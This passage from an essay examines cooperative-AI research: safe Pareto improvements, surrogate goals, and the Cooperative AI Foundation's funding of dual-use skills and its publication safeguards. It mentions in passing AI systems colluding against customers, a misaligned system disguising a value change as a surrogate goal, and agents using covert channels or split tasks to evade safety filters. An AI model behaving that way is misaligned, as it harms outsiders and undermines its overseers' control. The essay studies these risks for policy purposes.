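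This could just shift the disagreement to which improvement to propose. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list several outcomes it would accept and adjust the list after reading the other's code. The programs then choose from the outcomes that appear on both lists. Ana's program can add Wednesday as a fallback without giving up its chance of getting Monday.

They prove that players then have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning an outcome where no alternative would make one player better off without hurting another. In the meeting example, each owner's minimum is 1, which is what either would get by conceding completely.

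The proof depends on several conditions:

- The programs can read each other's code exactly, and everyone takes part.
- Players know one another's payoffs and choose their programs independently.
- A player who expects the same payoff from two programs picks the one that is more open to renegotiation.
- Each player is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fallback outcomes.

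The last condition is the most demanding. Ana has to be certain that Ben's program will not bargain harder because hers has a fallback. In practice she could often tolerate some doubt. Suppose that without a fallback, Ben's program would accept Monday half the time and clash with hers the other half, so she would average 1.5. The fallback gives her 1 in each clash. But suppose that in the cases where Ben's program would have accepted Monday, there is now a chance *k* that it holds out for a day that gives her only 1. Her average is then 2 − *k*, so she gains from having the fallback if *k* is below one half. This is not a guarantee, because it depends on her estimate of how Ben's program will behave.

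The guaranteed minimum also does little for victims of extortion. In the threat game, the efficient outcomes are those in which the threatener does not attack. The worst of these for the target is to hand over 4 and keep 6, so its guaranteed minimum is 6, the same as it would have after giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players in mixed-motive games do not always have a reason to adopt improvements beyond the minimum.

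### Obstacles to adoption

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being pushed to. Its agenda focuses on how people or early AI systems could prevent this by mistake.

A fallback may encourage greed. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10, and each gets 1 if they fight. Ben will certainly accept an even split, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that he will let Ana have 7. Demanding 7 gives her an average of ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, so she asks for 5.

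Now suppose they agree to replace any fight with a peaceful fallback worth 4 each. Demanding 7 then gives Ana an average of ½ × 7 + ½ × 4 = 5.5, so she demands it, and Ben's average falls from 5 to 3.5. The fallback is better than a fight for both of them, but agreeing to it leaves Ben worse off because Ana changes her demand.

Ben can protect himself by taking part only if Ana demands what she would have demanded had he stayed out. The Center calls this property participation independence. Ben then has to check what Ana's software would have done in a situation that never arose. He may be able to do so by reading her code, but few companies would let a rival read theirs.

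Some researchers want a stricter property, which the Center calls foreknowledge independence. Suppose an AI system demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. This system passes the first test but fails the stricter one. If it meets someone who refuses to take part, its higher demand makes a real fight more likely. The Center has not settled whether the stricter property is necessary.

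Timing may also matter. An agent that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal still has something to lose, because it cares about that goal. If it sets them beforehand, knowing that future threats will be harmless, it may demand more. Developers could therefore undermine the method by letting a system make other bargaining commitments before it adopts the surrogate goal.

They could also rule it out with a safety measure that seems sensible. The Center gives the example of forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would prevent further destruction. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. This exception would need great care, because a misaligned system might claim that some other change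 to its values was a surrogate goal.

The agenda also identifies a weakness in DiGiovanni and colleagues' published method. The method offers the fallback to any program of the right type, including one that bargains more aggressively, so bargaining aggressively carries little risk. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix the weakness but has not yet confirmed this formally.

Oesterheld's more basic objection is that showing a new strategy beats the old one does not show that it is the best choice. In the threat game, a target that pays half the time raises its average from 5 to 8 by using the token. But it would keep all 10 if it could convince the threatener in advance that it would never pay. The proof compares the token only with the original strategy, so it does not show that the target should prefer the token to a firm refusal.

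### Safe for whom?

A safe Pareto improvement protects only the players included in the analysis. Suppose two shops cannot agree on how to divide a market, and by default they fight a price war that drives their profits to zero. Instead, they agree to charge the cartel price and divide the profit according to who wins a price war simulated by software.

In the earlier cartel example, the shops gain 16 and their customers lose 24. Neither shop can be worse off than in the price war, so the change is safe for both of them, but it is also a cartel. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, acknowledge that better cooperation between highly capable AI systems could help them collude at people's expense, but leave that problem out of their analysis.

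An improvement may not exist, or may help only one player. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method found an improvement in about 6 per cent of them.

A newer method found an improvement in 46 per cent of games. The players first play a symbolic version of the game, for example by writing down their choices, and commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result. In about 71 per cent of the games where this worked, only one player could gain. Where both could gain but preferred different improvements, the one that a player preferred gave the other, on average, only about 9 per cent of the most it could have gained. The games had random payoffs, unlike real disputes, so these figures are more useful for comparing the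 methods than for predicting how often either would help.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose a scheme that works in many more games but requires an outside investor. In one version of Chicken, the two drivers' combined payoff is −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. The drivers promise to avoid a real crash, but to pay the investor 24 if their symbolic game ends in one. An investor who thinks each driver will refuse to swerve one time in six expects a symbolic crash in one game in 36, and would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the promise.

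The drivers share that money whatever happens. The investor has only an ordinary bet and loses 0.67 if there is no crash. The scheme also requires the drivers not to commit to reckless play before the sale, because they could use such a commitment to raise the price.

### What the guarantees attach to

The table compares these results with the protection a second signature gives when the law limits what others can do to someone who refuses to sign.

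| Guarantee | Who benefits | Main assumptions | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information does not rule out the best outcome | All players | They agree on which outcome is best | The situation |
| Nobody does worse than under the original strategies | The bargainers | They treat equivalent games alike and do not raise their demands | A strategy |
| Nobody does worse than by conceding completely | The bargainers | Their programs are readable, and nobody punishes a fallback | A strategy |
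| Nobody loses by refusing a deal | Anyone asked to sign | Someone enforces the limits on threats | An institution |

None of these guarantees applies to a skill itself. An agent that can use a surrogate goal can choose not to adopt one, and an agent that can write a renegotiating program can also write a program that never backs down. A proof that a skill never lowers welfare would have to cover users who want to lower it. Only skills that could never leave anyone worse off are sure to meet that standard, and very few useful skills are like that, since even the ability to give money away can be used for bribery.

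A guarantee about a strategy holds only while agents follow that strategy, but institutions can constrain agents that would rather behave differently. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends safe improvements to someone who chooses the game others will play, such as the designer of an auction or a market. The designer can compare two sets of rules without predicting exactly how people will behave under either.

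The designer can also rank outcomes differently from the players. A regulator could count a change as an improvement only if customers were no worse off, which would rule out the shops' simulated price war. The guarantee would then cover customers as well as shops, provided the regulator had included everyone affected and could enforce the rules.

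## What did researchers and funders do about the remaining risk?

No test or proof could show that a cooperative skill was safe, so funders had to judge for themselves which research to support. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which has a $15 million pledge from Macroscopic Ventures, publishes its mission, grant criteria and awards, so outsiders can follow some of its choices.

### The commitment of 2022

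In an early mission statement on its first website, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it would consider how tractable, important and neglected a line of research was, and acknowledged that not every advance in cooperative AI would benefit everyone. It did not discuss differential progress or say that it would favour some cooperative skills over others.

The statement is undated, but it cites the 2021 commentary in *Nature*. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) was still using that website to announce Clifton and Martin's seminar of 10 March 2022, so the statement was probably written between the commentary and the seminar. The foundation was not yet taking grant applications then.

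In a later version, the Cooperative AI Foundation commits itself to differential progress and refers readers to the "recent seminar", so it must have written this version after 10 March 2022. Clifton was already affiliated with the foundation when he spoke. He and Dafoe, who both raised the problem, are now trustees and help govern the organisation that has to deal with it.

The foundation is committed to advancing cooperative skills significantly compared with dual-use ones, which does not rule out paying for dual-use work. A funder could spend nine-tenths of its money on safer skills and the rest on methods for influencing opponents, and still claim to meet this commitment. Whether that claim was true would depend on how much progress each grant produced, which is much harder to measure than spending.

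In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) described its aim as understanding and "controlling" cooperation in advanced AI. It said it avoided the word "encourage" because some cooperation between AI systems might be undesirable.

### What reviewers ask

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* are impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. Under "risk", reviewers ask whether a project might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether it has appropriate measures to manage them. The foundation's call for PhD fellows, as copied on the grant-listing site Granted AI, includes much the same question.

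A project can therefore be risky and still qualify if its safeguards are good enough. The foundation does not say how much weight it gives each criterion. Suppose reviewers score a proposal out of 10 on each one and give it 9 for impact, 8 each for tractability, neglectedness and cost-effectiveness, and 2 for safety. If they average the scores, it gets 7 and beats a proposal that scores 6 on everything, but if they reject anything with a safety score below 3, it loses. Applicants can't tell from the criteria which approach is closer to what reviewers do.

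The Cooperative AI Foundation's choice of research topics may matter more than its risk question, which can only stop or change a bad project. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave especially high priority to measuring capabilities and propensities relevant to cooperation. The foundation also prefers metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses, so it is paying researchers to develop the measure that reviewers lack. Hatz's project on coercive capabilities is one result.

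The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)* also invites research on whether, and how far, differential development of beneficial skills is possible. The foundation has therefore committed to a policy whose main assumption it treats as an open question. This is defensible, since waiting for an answer would also be a choice about what to fund, but the commitment is partly a bet that the assumption is true.

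### Dual-use skills among the grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation continued to fund dual-use skills after adopting the policy. The table gives four examples from its grant summaries. The summaries do not include risk assessments, so the last column is an inference from the research on threats, deception and exploitation.

| Recipient and dates | Grant | Work funded | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
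| University College London, 2023 | £10,000 | Testing opponent shaping on new learners and extending it to more complex games | Teaching a partner to accept exploitation |
| Harvard, 2024 | $140,000 | Algorithms for an agent that commits to a strategy before others respond | Committing first to a threat |
| Cornell, 2023–2025 | $123,682 | Defining intent, and ways for agents to signal it and punish unreliable signals | Convincing false signals, or coercive punishment |
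| Washington and Berkeley, 2023–2025 | $450,000 | Measuring negotiation, deception and the modelling of others in language models | Using the scores to train a better deceiver |

The Harvard project shows the difficulty. The researchers wanted the agent that commits first, such as the designer of a market or a set of rules, to promote cooperation among the others. But a threatener also wants to commit first. A better algorithm for finding the best commitment would help both designers and threateners, unless it worked only for designers.

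These grants show that the foundation did not treat "dual-use" as a reason to refuse funding. They don't prove that it broke its commitment, because opponent shaping can lead two learners out of mutual defection, and a good way to measure deception can help people defend themselves against it.

### The joint call of 2026

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences in a larger programme, with support from Google's charitable arm. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of AI agents run by different parties. The funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

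The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for judging proposals:

- fit with the research agenda
- scientific quality
- potential impact
- whether the work needs philanthropic money
- feasibility
- the team's expertise
- cost
- anything specific to an individual funder

There is no separate criterion for harm that the research itself might cause, although the foundation's own programme has one. The funders may still check for such harm. They say they will judge proposals as a whole, and any funder can attach its own conditions to an award.

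The full request for proposals, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, "including their general cooperative capabilities", unless it has a clear safety motivation. Adding a safety analysis afterwards does not bring a project into scope if its main product is a better-performing system. This is stricter than the foundation's 2022 commitment, under which the goal could be a more capable cooperator.

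The request also requires simulated environments to let researchers study dangerous group behaviour without any risk that it escapes into real use. On commitment, the funders are especially interested in promises that depend on each other, verifiable ways to revoke authority, and other approaches that reduce the downside. These preferences are similar to Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion that multilateral commitments might be safer than one-sided ones.

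However, the exclusion depends on a project's purpose, and a project with a good purpose can still produce something harmful. The funders invite evaluations of whether groups of agents can develop covert channels or split up a task to get past safety filters. A team could meet every condition, discover a new way to do either, and then have to decide whether to publish the method. The request includes no rule for that decision.

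The funders also reject proposals that use only simple games. They want research on frontier agents working with realistic tools. This should produce findings that apply outside the laboratory, but it also makes any successful attack more useful to criminals.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* also excludes technical work on unequal access to agents, because the funders consider it a separate research agenda. Anyone relying on the hypothesis that widely shared skills do more good than harm would need to find that research elsewhere.

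The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* addresses misuse more directly by offering to fund work that prevents collusion and manipulation. It also seeks agents that coordinate on Pareto improvements, so the institute too has to consider whether those agents might benefit insiders at outsiders' expense.

### "Others will build these skills anyway"

The commonest defence of working on dual-use skills is the foundation employee's argument that others are already building them.

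Cecilia Elena Tilli, then the Cooperative AI Foundation's associate director for research and grants, made a narrower argument in a November 2025 article for the foundation. She wrote that the financial incentives to give agents certain properties are strong and the prospects for regulation are limited. The main question might then become how to reduce the risks as companies deploy such agents, rather than whether to allow them.

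Good evidence supports the factual part of this argument in the case of persuasion. The charity Founders Pledge says that frontier models are already surprisingly adept at manipulating people and often comply with requests to persuade users towards harmful ends. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters. Commercial demand for persuasive chatbots did not depend on cooperative AI grants.

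The argument is weaker for skills that don't yet exist. Tilli described the language-model agents of 2025 as not very strategic or goal-oriented, and wrote that some of the most worrying behaviour was unlikely to appear until agents pursued goals more consistently. She expected them to improve, so researchers may have only a little time in which their choices could still affect which skills arrive first.

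Even when a skill is certain to be developed, its timing matters. Suppose companies will develop a manipulative skill in three years, and it will then cause a net harm of 6 units a year. A grant that helps someone build it a year sooner adds 6 units of harm.

The argument that others will build such skills anyway also gives funders a reason not to pay for building them, for example through a grant for a better negotiator. Under its neglectedness criterion, the foundation already marks down projects that have significant commercial value or would soon happen without its support. The argument instead supports spending on tests, defences and institutions that companies neglect.

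### Does measuring a skill help someone build it?

Funders who accept this reasoning may turn to evaluation, because measuring a dangerous skill is often safer than creating it. Developers can use tests to detect the skill before release, and regulators can use the results as evidence that they would otherwise have to rely on the company for.

But developers can also train a system to do well on a test. Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios for groups of learning agents, was from the start part of a method for building AI systems. In a February 2022 seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Joel Leibo of DeepMind presented it as a way to reverse engineer human cooperation and build cooperative general-purpose AI.

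The Cooperative AI Foundation records that it then gave $134,175 towards a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot. The contest offered $10,000 in prizes and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Its scenarios tested skills including bargaining and enforcing commitments. As well as measuring how well agents could bargain, the contest gave teams a reason to make them better at it. That may have been worthwhile, since the contest rewarded cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

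Good design can make this problem worse. In its guidelines on evaluations, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to explain why AI progress won't soon make their test too easy, and suggests a sliding scale of difficulty. A test that stays hard also stays useful as a training target. Checking that a test detects uncooperative properties is valuable, but it involves developing agents that have them. The guidelines allow this if the properties could plausibly arise from realistic training.

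Research into how skills arise has a similar drawback. The foundation wants general conclusions about which features of training cause a cooperation-relevant skill. Developers could use such findings to teach coercion on purpose as well as to avoid teaching it by accident.

An evaluation is still worth funding if it prevents more harm than it adds. Suppose a grant pays for a test of the earlier skill, which will cause a net harm of 6 a year from year three. The test is ready when the skill arrives and lets developers halve the harm. Without the grant, the test would come two years later, so the grant prevents 3 of harm a year for two years, or 6 in total. But if the test also helps developers train the skill, the skill may arrive *k* years early. Even with the test in use, this adds 3*k* of harm, so the grant does more good than harm only if *k* is below 2.

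Evaluation has a comfortable margin on these figures, because few tests are likely to make a skill appear two years earlier. The margin would shrink if developers ignored the warning and used only the scores. Nobody appears to have estimated *k* for a real test of cooperative or coercive skill.

Published results can also help people who don't train models. Smith and colleagues reported which models refused to coerce other agents and which made threats in every run. Two of the researchers are due to present the work at a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar in November 2026. Developers and buyers need this information, but it would also help an extorter choose a model. Keeping scenarios and model names private would reduce the risk but make the results harder for other researchers to check.

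### Judgement before publication

Researchers make many such decisions themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course advises caution and consultation because a decision to publish often can't be reversed. In the unit's longest exercise, students have 45 minutes to search the papers from earlier units for any that might do harm and any that carry no such risk.

A simple calculation supports the emphasis on irreversibility. Suppose a new method would do 10 units of good if it is safe, or 30 units of harm if criminals can adapt it, and its inventors put the chance of harm at 20 per cent. Publishing at once brings an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose three months of testing would show whether the method is safe, and would lower the total by 1 either way. Testing first and publishing only a safe method brings an average of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The inventors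 would have much less reason to wait if they could recall a published paper.

Careful judgement by each team may still not be enough, because one team's mistake can make a method available to everyone. Suppose five laboratories discover the same harmful technique, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If they consulted one another and all followed the majority, the chance of publication would fall below 1 per cent. Consultation is therefore the most valuable part of the course's advice, but it reduces the risk this much only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Researchers with the same training and the same hopes for their field may all overlook the same danger.

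Reviewers also need to agree on which test to apply, since the same skill can pass one and fail another. Tilli lists coerciveness, deception and persuasiveness among the properties for researchers to evaluate, but she does not say which of the listed properties are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and where it is used. Her caution is reasonable, but it leaves reviewers without a common standard.

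The Cooperative AI Foundation has at least changed who decides on grants. According to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, outside researchers held most of the decision-making power in 2024, and the committee's membership varied from round to round. The foundation found it hard to learn from earlier decisions this way. Since 2025, its own staff have made the final recommendations, and advisers can comment and give independent recommendations. Staff who see every round should judge risk more consistently, though they could also underestimate the same risk every time.

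### Has anyone stopped a project?

There appears to be no public record of the foundation declining to make a grant, asking researchers to withhold a result, or redirecting a project because of possible misuse.

The review of the 2024 grant programme comes closest to such a record. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded three proposals that year, worth about £660,000, and asked two more applicants for revisions. Together, the five proposals came to less than half of its budget. The foundation says it rejected most of the others because they were outside its scope, and does not mention misuse. One successful applicant had first revised the proposal, and the other two had to accept conditions based on reviewers' comments. Some of those changes may have concerned safety, but the foundation has not published them.

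*Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) summarises the Cooperative AI Foundation's work to the end of 2024. It describes grants, contests, fellowships and events, but no project that was stopped or changed because of risk. None of the post titles on the foundation's blog up to September 2026 mentions withheld results either.

This is only weak evidence that the safeguards have had no effect. Funders rarely publish details of the applicants they turn down, and a detailed account of a refusal could point others towards the dangerous method. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record, and the risk question may also discourage people from applying.

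The foundation could avoid that problem by publishing only how many proposals it rejected or changed because of possible misuse, and the broad category of skill involved. Outsiders would then know whether the risk of misuse ever affects a decision.
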